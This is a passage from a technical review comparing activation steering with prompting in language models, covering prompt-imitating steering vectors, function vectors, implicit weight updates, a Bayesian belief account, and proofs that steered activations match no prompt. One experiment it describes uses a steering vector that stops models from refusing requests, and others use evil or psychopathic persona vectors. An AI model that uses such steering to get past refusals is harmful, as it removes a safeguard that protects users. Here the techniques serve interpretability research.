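The probe partly resembles attention to an instruction. Both $w\cdot h$ and an attention score are dot products that depend on the current activation, but the softmax weight in attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

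To collect training data for a trait, the researchers had the model answer questions with an instruction to show that trait. A judge model scored each answer for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only those that passed on both. They then ran the model on each answer with PSR instead of the instruction, and trained PSR to minimise the squared distance between the resulting activations and those from the run with the instruction. Since the data contain only cases where the prompt worked, PSR can in principle be more reliable than the prompt.

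They tried PSR at one layer and at all layers, with a separate probe and direction for each layer. They also tried a second training objective, which makes the prompted answer more probable without requiring the activations to match.

### Results on personas and concepts

The persona test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Since stronger steering tends to reduce coherence, the researchers compared methods at the average coherence that prompting reached. The table gives the judge's scores out of 100, averaged over the three traits. All the vectors except difference in means were trained to match prompted activations.

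| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at all layers scored higher than the prompt in all three models, though by only about one point in the two Llama models. Varying the steering strength between tokens helped a lot when only one layer was steered. When all layers were steered, it made little difference in Qwen and lowered the score in the smaller Llama model. Most of the improvement over difference in means therefore came from steering every layer and training on prompted activations.

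The best one-layer PSR vectors needed a larger loss of coherence to match the prompt. When the researchers let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, one-layer PSR scored 98.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and 83.3 in Qwen. Both scores were higher than the prompt's, but the prompt produced more coherent answers.

On AxBench's unrelated concepts, PSR at all layers scored 0.871 with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with Gemma 2 9B. It beat HyperSteer, and it also beat prompts, which scored 0.731 and 1.075. Constant vectors at all layers, trained the same way as PSR, scored 0.783 and 1.053, so PSR's variable strength did help here.

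PSR's advantage over prompts came entirely from including the concept more often or more clearly. In the 2B model, PSR scored 1.06 for concept and the prompt scored 0.72, but PSR's relevance rating was lower, at 1.43 compared with 1.76. In the 9B model, PSR scored 1.20 for concept and the prompt 1.06, while PSR's relevance rating was 1.74 compared with 1.86. Someone who cares more about a relevant answer than about the concept might still prefer the prompt.

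The training objective mattered too. With PSR at one layer of the 2B model, training to match activations gave 0.367, and training to make the sample answers more probable gave 0.618. The order reversed in the 9B model, where matching activations gave 0.900 and the other objective gave 0.667.

### Format instructions and the limits of one direction

PSR did less well on instructions such as writing without commas, answering in JSON (a structured data format) or dividing the answer into sections. A program checked whether each answer followed the instruction, and the table gives the percentage that did, averaged over 12 types of instruction. "Activations" means that training matched the prompted activations, and "answers" means that it made the prompted answers more probable.

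| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer, answers | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer, activations | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| PSR, one layer, answers | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers, activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| PSR, all layers, answers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
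| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt with one-layer PSR, answers | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

A constant vector at one layer was almost useless in three of the models, while PSR at the same layer worked more than half the time. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the strength should vary between tokens. Combining PSR with the written instruction worked best, though it lowered coherence (from 81.5 to 75.5 in Mistral 7B).

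PSR falls short partly because it has only one direction per type, so it can't adjust for details that change between requests. Five of the 12 types contain such a detail, such as whether the answer should have two sections or three. Without these five types, PSR at all layers, trained on answers, beat the prompt in three of the four models and lost in Gemma 2 9B, 78.1% to 85.4%.

The rest of the shortfall probably comes from PSR having a single direction at each layer, since it can vary only the strength from token to token. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the distance to the prompted activations. An instruction to answer in JSON, for example, requires an opening brace at the start, quotation marks and colons in the middle, and a closing brace at the end.

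Suppose an instruction changes one token's activation by $(3,0)$ and another's by $(0,3)$. The squared lengths add up to 18. Any single direction can reproduce at most 9 of that, even with the best coefficient for each token, while two directions can reproduce all of it. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest extending PSR to a few directions per layer but have not tested this. They also designed PSR for single instructions, so it cannot yet replace a system prompt with many.

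Training on answers works better here because any vector that produces the right format is enough, even if it doesn't reproduce the prompt's effect on activations.

### How close the activations come

To measure how well a method imitates a prompt, the researchers took the change that it makes to an activation, $\hat\Delta_i$, and computed its distance from the prompt's change relative to the size of the prompt's change:

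$$\frac{\lVert\Delta_i-\hat\Delta_i\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

A perfect copy gives 0, and no steering gives 1. If the prompt's change is $(4,2)$ and the vector's is $(3,1)$, the distance between them is 1.41 and the prompt's change has length 4.47, so the result is $1.41/4.47 = 0.32$. For comparison, the researchers measured the distance between prompts that ask for the same trait in different words.

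For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, PSR at all layers produced the activations closest to those of the original prompt. From layer 10 on, they were closer than the activations from a reworded prompt. The other models and traits showed similar trends.

Vectors applied at a single layer gave results above 1 at that layer, which is worse than no steering by this measure. A few layers later, the results fell below 1. The sizes of the changes at each token also came to resemble those produced by the prompt, even for a constant vector. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that later layers partly correct the unnatural change made by the vector.

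Another possible explanation is that a prompt's effect grows in later layers, which makes a fixed error smaller relative to it. But this growth alone could only bring the measure down towards 1. The measure can fall below 1 only if the vector's effect points partly in the same direction as the prompt's.

Constant vectors and PSR vectors at all layers both came close to the prompted activations from the early middle layers on, but the vectors themselves had low cosine similarity. Training fits all the layers together, so one layer's vector can make up for errors at another. A vector that imitates a prompt well therefore does not reliably describe what the prompt does at its layer.

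### Replacing a prompt token by changing another token

For a single attention head, we can work out exactly when a vector can have the same effect as an added token. Zhu and Zhu compare appending one token to a prompt with adding a vector to the prompt's existing last token.

Suppose the last token has an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 2, the appended token has 3 and 6, and the rest of the text has 4 and 1. The head's output is $(4\times1+1\times2+3\times6)/8=3$. If we drop the appended token, raise the last token's exponentiated score to 4, and change its value to the weighted average of the two tokens' values, $(1\times2+3\times6)/4=5$, the output is still $(4\times1+4\times5)/8=3$.

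A single vector has to change both the token's score and its value by the right amounts. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if some direction in activation space changes the token's score without changing its value. Their proof covers one head, with all other activations held fixed.

The match depends on the query. For a later token with a different query, the original scores might be 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 3. The combined value should then be $(2\times2+1\times6)/3$, or about 3.3, but the steered token still has a value of 5. The match still holds if the query changes only in directions perpendicular to two particular vectors. In a head whose queries have 128 numbers, the query can therefore vary freely in at least 126 dimensions. The error grows at most in proportion to how far the query moves outside those dimensions.

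Longer prompts are harder to replace with a vector, because each extra token can add another direction in which the query must not change. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch in attention output tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and with the number of tokens to which the same vector was applied, so steering more positions does not necessarily imitate the prompt better.

These vectors depend on the particular prompt and text, but Zhu and Zhu found that they correlate highly with difference-in-means vectors. This correlation gives some support to using difference in means as a substitute for a short prompt.

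### Task vectors and function vectors

Prompts can also contain examples instead of instructions. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model will probably continue with "small", although the prompt doesn't name the task. This is *in-context learning*, a change in behaviour caused by examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In 2023, two groups found that they could extract a vector representing the task from such a prompt and apply it to a new input without examples.

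*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains how task vectors and function vectors differ. Hendel, Geva and Globerson took a *task vector* directly from the residual stream of a prompt with examples, based on the idea that the model first infers the task from the examples and then applies the result to the query. A *function vector* comes from the outputs of a few attention heads.

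Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for these heads by replacing one head's output at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. If $\mathcal A$ is the set of heads that matter most and $\bar o_{\ell k}$ is the average output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$ on prompts for the task, the function vector is

$$v=\sum_{(\ell,k)\in\mathcal A}\bar o_{\ell k}$$

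Adding $v$ to the residual stream at the last token of an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task. This worked on bare queries and in ordinary prose, which looked unlike the lists of examples $v$ came from. The effects were strong in the middle layers.

The function vectors often contained information about which outputs are possible. For a task such as naming a country's capital, the vector could make all city names more likely. But Todd and colleagues could not rebuild a working function vector from this information alone, so the vector must also contain information about how inputs relate to outputs. They could also, to some extent, add function vectors together to make the model perform a more complex task.

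To find the heads, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their output on the task's prompts differs from the prediction based on the corpus average. This avoids the search over replacements.

Examples and instructions for the same task seem to work partly through different attention heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) made function vectors from both kinds of prompt. It also made mixed vectors, using the heads that mattered for one kind of prompt and those heads' activations from the other. The mixed vectors were less accurate in every case. Heads found with instructions were more useful for building vectors from examples than the other way round. So a vector that reproduces an instruction's effect may differ from the one that examples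 would produce.

Function vectors, like the effects of instructions, are concentrated at particular tokens, but these are the tokens where the model is about to apply the task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective function vectors tended to come only from the colon just before an answer.

A single task vector also has limits like those of PSR's single direction. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that an injected vector acts like a single example, and that the model can then apply only a *rank-one* mapping. A rank-one matrix has the form $M=uv^{\top}$, so every output $Mx=u\,(v\cdot x)$ is a multiple of $u$. Such a mapping cannot pair arbitrary inputs with arbitrary outputs one to one, and task vectors failed on general tasks of this kind. The analysis uses simplified transformers without a softmax, but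 similar patterns appeared in real language models.

### Context as a change to the weights

A prompt doesn't change the weights, but one can calculate a weight change that would have the same effect on a given token. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for it.

Take a simplified layer with an attention block followed by an MLP, and leave out residual connections. Let $a$ be the attention output at a token without the context, and $a+\delta$ the output with it. The first MLP matrix $W$ then receives $a+\delta$ instead of $a$. The same result follows from keeping $a$ and changing the matrix by

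$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa+W\delta=W(a+\delta)$. The change has rank one. Many other changes would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a=(2,0)$ and $\delta=(0,2)$. Then

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and $(W+\Delta W)a=(2,2)$, which is $a+\delta$.

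The derivation requires only that the attention output without the context is not zero and that a later layer multiplies it by a matrix. The formula also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention or if the weights are random, so the fact that it holds for transformers does not explain why they are good at learning from examples.

Residual connections also carry the context's effect around the MLP. To reproduce that part, Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the MLP's output bias, which amounts to adding a steering vector. But $\delta$ and $\Delta W$ are different for each token, so the result does not reduce a prompt to a single fixed vector or weight change. Dherin and colleagues call the update *implicit* because the computer never performs it.

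They also show that adding context tokens one by one changes the implicit weights in steps that can be written as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form alone means little, since any sequence of additions can be written that way. Their experiments are better evidence. In a transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples, the implicit updates reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions.

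Two other papers extended the result to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covered every token position, later layers and standard layer normalisation. Models such as Gemma and Llama have no output bias to absorb $\delta$, but *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that changes to other weights can absorb it. These weights include the MLP's last matrix in Llama and the scale of a normalisation step in Gemma.

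Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B with a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt and calculated new weights for every token of the answer. At 32-bit precision, the model chose the same tokens as it did with the prompt. At the lower precision common in practice, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised that to 100%. The results confirm the algebra, but the method saves no computation because the software has to run the model with the full prompt to calculate each update. The researchers also warn that the equivalence does not show that a transformer carries out such an algorithm.

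### One change for all tokens

To store an instruction permanently, one needs a single change that works for every token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best compromise. If $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ are the differences that an instruction makes to the attention output at $n$ tokens, the fixed vector with the smallest total squared error is their average:

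$$\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

They present this as a justification for difference in means. The average is the best constant vector by this measure, but it can still be a poor one. For example, if the differences at two tokens are $(4,2)$ and $(0,0)$, the average is $(2,1)$, which is too weak for the first and too strong for the second. Steering vectors also often come from averages over different texts, while these differences compare the same tokens with and without an instruction.

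Mazzawi and colleagues therefore add a fixed matrix change $M$, chosen to make $Ma_i$ as close as possible to $W\delta_i$ over all tokens. Because $M$ multiplies the attention output $a_i$, its effect can differ in size and direction from token to token. This makes it more flexible than PSR, but it has far more parameters to fit.

They applied both changes at every layer of Gemma 3 1B. They then compared the patched model, which received no instruction, to the original model, which received the instruction in its prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

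| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Patched model, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up one of 32 invented entries | 100 | 91 |

Ten examples were enough to compute the patch for arithmetic. When the task was to rewrite toxic comments politely, the patched model's output was toxic 6.2% of the time, about the same as with the instruction (6.7%), but it kept less of the original meaning. The patches that stored invented entries worked much less well when the questions used a different template from the patch's training examples, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

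## Are prompting and steering the same kind of intervention?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompting and steering are the same kind of intervention, because a single equation describes how examples in a prompt and a steering vector change a model's answers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that they are different, because a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. Both could be right, since the first argument is about the model's behavior and the second is about its internal activations.

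### Examples as evidence, a vector as a prior

Suppose a chatbot can answer either as a psychopath would ($c$) or in some other way ($c'$). Bigelow and colleagues call the probability of $c$, given the prompt $x$, the model's *belief* in $c$. They assume that it equals the probability of an answer that fits the persona. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

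The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*, before any examples. The second is the evidence, or how much better $c$ explains the prompt than $c'$ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If $L$ is the logarithm of the odds on the left, then $p/(1-p)=e^{L}$, where $p$ is short for $p(c\mid x)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

This is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve. It is steepest at $L=0$, where the probability is 50%, and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

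Each question in the prompt with an answer that fits the persona adds evidence against $c'$, but earlier studies found that each further example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore discount the $n$th example by a factor of $n^{-\alpha}$, which makes the total evidence from $N$ examples about $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. Without the discount, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. With $\alpha=0.5$, four times as many examples give twice as much evidence.

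A steering vector changes the prior odds. Following the linear representation hypothesis, Bigelow and colleagues assume that an activation $h$ is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the log-odds of the concept with direction $d$ are $d\cdot h+b$. If $m$ is the steering coefficient (since $\alpha$ already has a meaning here), steering gives

$$d\cdot(h+m\,d)+b=d\cdot h+b+m\lVert d\rVert^2$$

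The added term is the same for every activation, so it works like a change in what the model believed before reading the prompt. Putting examples and steering together gives the paper's closed form:

$$L=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ now stands for the log prior odds without steering. The researchers fit $a$ to the data instead of computing it from $d$, because a difference-in-means vector only approximates the true direction. Setting $L=0$ gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

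$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

As an invented example, let $L=-4+2m+0.5\sqrt N$. $L$ reaches zero with 64 examples when there is no steering ($m=0$), with 16 when $m=1$, and with none when $m=2$. The table gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

| | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 examples | 12% | 50% | 88% |
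| 64 examples | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Raising $m$ from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to the log-odds. This raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples and by 38 points with 16. Near the crossover, a slightly stronger vector or a few more examples can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a certain statement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements, so always agreeing would not count as adopting it. They used up to 128 examples and 29 steering coefficients from $-3$ to 3, and averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples. For each persona, they fitted four numbers, $a$,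 $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, to the resulting 725 averages.

To test the predictions, they left out about three neighbouring coefficients at a time and fitted the equation to the rest. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation was also 0.98 in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, it was 0.87.

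A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because the models often reached nearly 100% after a few examples, and any curve that levels off near 100% will match those points. Predicting where the crossover falls is harder, but the equation did this well too, with correlations for $N^*$ of 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma.

The fit supports the claim that the two effects add up in log-odds. If a vector had made each example count for more, the curves for different coefficients would have had different slopes. But the fit can't show that steering changes the prior rather than the evidence, because only their sum affects the answer. In the illustration, a vector with $m=1$ adds as much as the first 16 examples, so one could equally call it extra evidence. Bigelow and colleagues call it a prior because its effect should not depend on the input.

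That assumption holds better for averages than for single questions. If steering added the same positive amount to the log-odds for every input, no input would move the wrong way, but many did in tests by Braun and colleagues, who made their vectors by the same method. Bigelow and colleagues fitted only averages and acknowledge that the equation describes averages better than the raw data.

The account has other limits. Steering worked at only one or a few layers, and in Phi-4-mini it had no clear effect. The experiments covered only concepts that are either present or absent, except for one task with three possible labels. They used only one method of making vectors, and the prompts contained examples, not written instructions. An instruction such as "answer as a psychopath would" might count as a single strong piece of evidence, but the researchers did not test this.

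One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that examples and vectors act on the same thing. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples, and the vector's direction changed sharply after a single example. When they scaled these vectors to the length of the one computed without examples, the vectors steered less well. The researchers cannot yet explain this.

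### Stronger steering breaks the equation

At large coefficients, even with many examples in the prompt, the probability of a persona-fitting answer stopped following the sigmoid and moved towards 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question. The equation predicts that a stronger vector always strengthens the persona, so it applies only within a limited range of coefficients.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of coefficients on the same psychopathy questions and on longer answers, using the same layers of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one with the concept ($A_p$) and one without it ($A_n$). The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities measures *preference* for the concept, and their sum measures *utility*, the tendency to give a sensible answer with or without the concept.

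Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 6% and 2%. The odds are then 3 to 1 in favor of the concept, and the probabilities total 8%. If strong steering changes them to 0.6% and 0.02%, the odds rise to 30 to 1, but the total falls to 0.62%. The belief equation describes only the change in the odds.

Preference rose linearly for small coefficients, as the equation predicts, and then levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary text produces activations within a thin region of activation space, and that strong steering pushes activations out of that region, so later layers process them less reliably.

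LoRA and direct changes to the weights produced curves of much the same shape, even though changing the weights is a different intervention from prompting or steering. The shape is therefore weak evidence that prompting and steering share a mechanism.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that an S-shaped curve can arise without any assumption about beliefs. In the paper's simplified model, each token's pre-softmax score is a dot product with the activation, so adding a vector changes every score in proportion to the coefficient.

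In an example with three tokens, A and B express the target concept and C does not. Without steering, A scores $-4$, B scores $-1$ and C scores 0. Each unit of the steering coefficient adds 2 to A's score, 1 to B's and nothing to C's. As the coefficient goes from 0 to 2 to 5, the combined probability of A and B rises from 28% to 79% to almost 100%. But B's own probability rises from 27% to 58%, then falls to 12% because A overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most single tokens rise and fall in this way, and found similar patterns in eleven language models.

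A prompt and a vector may therefore favour different words even if they make a concept equally likely. A yes-or-no question can't reveal this difference, because each of the two behaviours is expressed by only one word.

### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

Mishra and colleagues compare prompting and steering by asking whether a prompt alone could produce the same activation as steering. Without steering, the model acts as a function from prompts to activations. This function is *injective* if different prompts always give different activations, and *surjective* if every possible activation comes from some prompt.

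There are only countably many prompts, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) explains that a vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many texts of each length. Activations form a continuous space if their entries can be any real number. Prompts can therefore produce only a countable set of points in that space, with zero total volume.

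Suppose, as a simplification, that activations are single numbers and that prompts produce only whole numbers. Adding a random number to an activation will almost surely give a number that no prompt produces. But a difference-in-means vector is not random, and the difference between two whole numbers is a whole number, so adding the vector could give an activation that some prompt also produces. Ruling this out takes a further argument about the network's weights.

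The argument relies on a transformer's activations being *real-analytic* functions of its weights, which means that a power series gives their exact values near any setting of the weights. (This requires smooth activation functions in the MLPs, which current language models have.) A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $\theta^2-1$ is zero only at $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$. The ReLU function $\max(0,\theta)$, which is not analytic, is zero for every negative $\theta$ but nonzero for every positive $\theta$.

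*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses this property to prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the weights. If even one setting of the weights makes these activations differ, the distance is zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Such a setting is easy to construct. For instance, if the prompts differ in an earlier token, one attention head can copy that token's information to the last position.

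Random initial weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of weight space but can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. After any finite number of steps, the prompts still almost surely have different activations. "Almost surely" allows for deliberately built exceptions, such as a model that gives two tokens the same embedding.

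Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts in six language models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting two activations as identical was a distance of one millionth.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same method to steering. Let $r(\theta)$ be the activation that a prompt produces with weights $\theta$, $v(\theta)$ a difference-in-means vector, and $r'(\theta)$ the activation from another prompt. They define

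$$g(\theta)=\big\lVert r'(\theta)-\big(r(\theta)+v(\theta)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The steering vector is the difference between two averages of activations, so it is also real-analytic in the weights, and so is $g$. The remaining step is to find one setting of the weights where $g$ is not zero.

Suppose the two prompts have the same length but end in different tokens. Consider weights for which every layer passes its input on unchanged and the two final tokens have perpendicular embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$. The steered activation $e_1+v$ equals $e_2$ only if $v=e_2-e_1$. That would require every text on the positive side of the contrast to end in the second token and every text on the negative side to end in the first. Real contrast sets are more varied, so $g$ is not zero for these weights. The proof uses similar arguments for other pairs of prompts.

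The probability of a match is therefore zero for each pair of prompts. There are only countably many pairs, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

The proof requires at least two texts on each side of the contrast. With one text on each side, an exact match is easy. If the vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", adding it to the activation for "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love".

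Someone could also choose a vector to produce such a match, but Mishra and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at the next token almost surely breaks it. For example, suppose one prompt's activations at two successive tokens are $(1,0)$ and $(2,5)$, and another's are $(3,1)$ and $(3,7)$. Adding $(2,1)$ to the first prompt's activations gives a match at the first token, $(3,1)$, but gives $(4,6)$ instead of $(3,7)$ at the second. The match would last only if the difference between the two prompts' activations stayed exactly the same from token to token.

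### Trying to recover a prompt from steered activations

No experiment can compare a steered activation with the activations of all possible prompts, but causal attention makes a partial search feasible because the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. Nikolaou and colleagues' SipIt algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one gives the observed activation, then fixes that token and searches for the next. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most 2.56 million trials, although there are $128{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts of that length. SipIt needs the activations at every position, not only the last.

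Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered the models with one vector that stops a model from refusing requests and another that gives it an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations in all three models. It failed at the first token every time on steered activations, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the steered one.

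The search covers every possible first token, and none reproduces the steered activations at that position. No prompt can therefore match the steered activations position by position, though a longer prompt might still reproduce them at later positions.

The researchers then took the closest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually recovered the original prompt, even with large coefficients. Given the reconstructed prompt, the model behaved as it does without steering. So the prompt whose activations were closest to the steered ones did not produce the steered behaviour.

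One possible reason is that the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the differences between tokens. Suppose two tokens have activations $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and steering adds $(0,10)$ to the first. The result is 10 away from the first token's original activation and about 10.8 from the second's, and the first stays closer however long the vector is. So the distance between two activations is a poor guide to how similarly they will make a model behave.

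In another test, Mishra and colleagues told Llama 3.2 1B to copy text it had written under steering. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those words did not match the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different internal states.

### What exact equality leaves open

By the injectivity theorem, two different prompts almost surely don't produce the same activation either. For example, "Answer in formal English" and "Please write formally" almost surely put a model in different states, but both are prompts and may have nearly the same effect. If two interventions had to produce equal activations to be the same kind, rewording a prompt would make it a different kind of intervention.

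Mishra and colleagues could reply that both of those activations come from prompts, whereas a steered one does not. But the activations that prompts produce are isolated points, so almost any change to one, however small, gives an activation that no prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues had to accept near matches in their own tests because rounding differs slightly when a computer processes several inputs together, which changes the activations. The exact theorem applies equally to a rounding error and a strong steering vector, so the size of the gap in the inversion test is better evidence that steering does something unusual.

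Different activations can also produce similar outputs. If a model always picks its most probable next token, it picks the same token whether that token's probability is 70% or 71%. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some prompt makes the model write exactly what it writes under steering.

The theorem doesn't cover soft prompts because their vectors can take any value, so there are uncountably many of them. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) finds that many building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective when their inputs are continuous. The difference between steering and prompting therefore comes partly from using continuous vectors instead of discrete text. Even so, a short soft prompt may not be able to reproduce every steered state. In a preliminary test, Mishra and colleagues trained prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors and could not reproduce the steered answers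 with them.

The theorem also assumes that numbers have unlimited precision, which no computer offers. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that, with finite precision, even soft prompts of a fixed length can lead to only finitely many outputs. Finite precision also allows only finitely many activations, and a coincidence no longer has a probability of exactly zero.

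Some long prompts must produce the same activation, because there are more possible prompts than possible activations. An activation of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so specifying a 2,000-token prompt takes about 34,000. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes how this can happen in practice when two long texts are nearly identical. Their final activations can become too similar for the computer's number format to represent the difference.

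*Quantisation*, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, makes such collisions more likely. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no collisions among sampled prompts when Llama 3 and Qwen models kept their activations at full precision or 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. Quantising only the weights seems less likely to cause collisions, since Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights.

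Even when two prompts share an activation, a steered activation may still match no prompt. When Mishra and colleagues repeated their inversion test on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, the steered activations were still far from those of any token. This result matters for comparing the two accounts because Bigelow and colleagues also used 4-bit models. The theorem does not strictly cover those models, but the experiment suggests that the gap between steered and prompted activations exists in them too.

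How far steering takes a model from its normal states depends on the method. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of moving between related concepts in tasks such as finding the day four days after Monday. Moving in a straight line through activation space produced outputs far from the model's normal ones, while following a surface fitted to the model's normal activations produced outputs closer to them.

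If the days of the week lay on a circle of radius 1, for example, a straight line between two opposite points would pass through the centre, a full unit from every normal activation. A path around the circle would never leave it. Both paths would almost surely miss every activation that a prompt produces, so testing for exact equality can't distinguish the method that gives natural outputs from the one that doesn't.

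### Two levels of description

Mishra and colleagues present their result as a reply to Bigelow and colleagues. They call the belief account a useful abstraction but say that steering and in-context learning are not mechanistically equivalent, because there may be no set of examples that reproduces a steered model's internal states.

The belief equation predicts only the log-odds of a concept, so it doesn't require such a set of examples. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, and different activations can give the same log-odds. For example, $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$ have the same dot product with the direction $(1,0)$, so they give the same log-odds if that direction represents the concept. They can still differ in every other respect. The two accounts would conflict only if Bigelow and colleagues claimed that examples and vectors produce the same activations, which their equation doesn't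 imply.

They go further, however, and describe both interventions as changing a belief that the model represents along a direction in its activations. Testing this claim about mechanism would require checking whether examples move activations along the steering vector by the amount that the change in log-odds predicts.

Mishra and colleagues placed examples of steered answers before a request and measured how far the resulting activations were from those produced by steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, the distance grew as they added examples, even once there were enough to change the model's behaviour. In the other two models, it rose only slightly. They conclude that examples and steering work by different means.

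Total distance is a poor test of the belief account because a long prompt changes activations in many ways unrelated to the concept. Suppose the original activation is $(0,0)$, steering moves it to $(3,0)$, and examples in the prompt move it to $(3,4)$. The examples produce the whole change along the steering direction, but they leave the activation 4 away from the steered one, farther than the original distance of 3. Measuring the component along the steering vector would separate the change in the concept from the unrelated changes.

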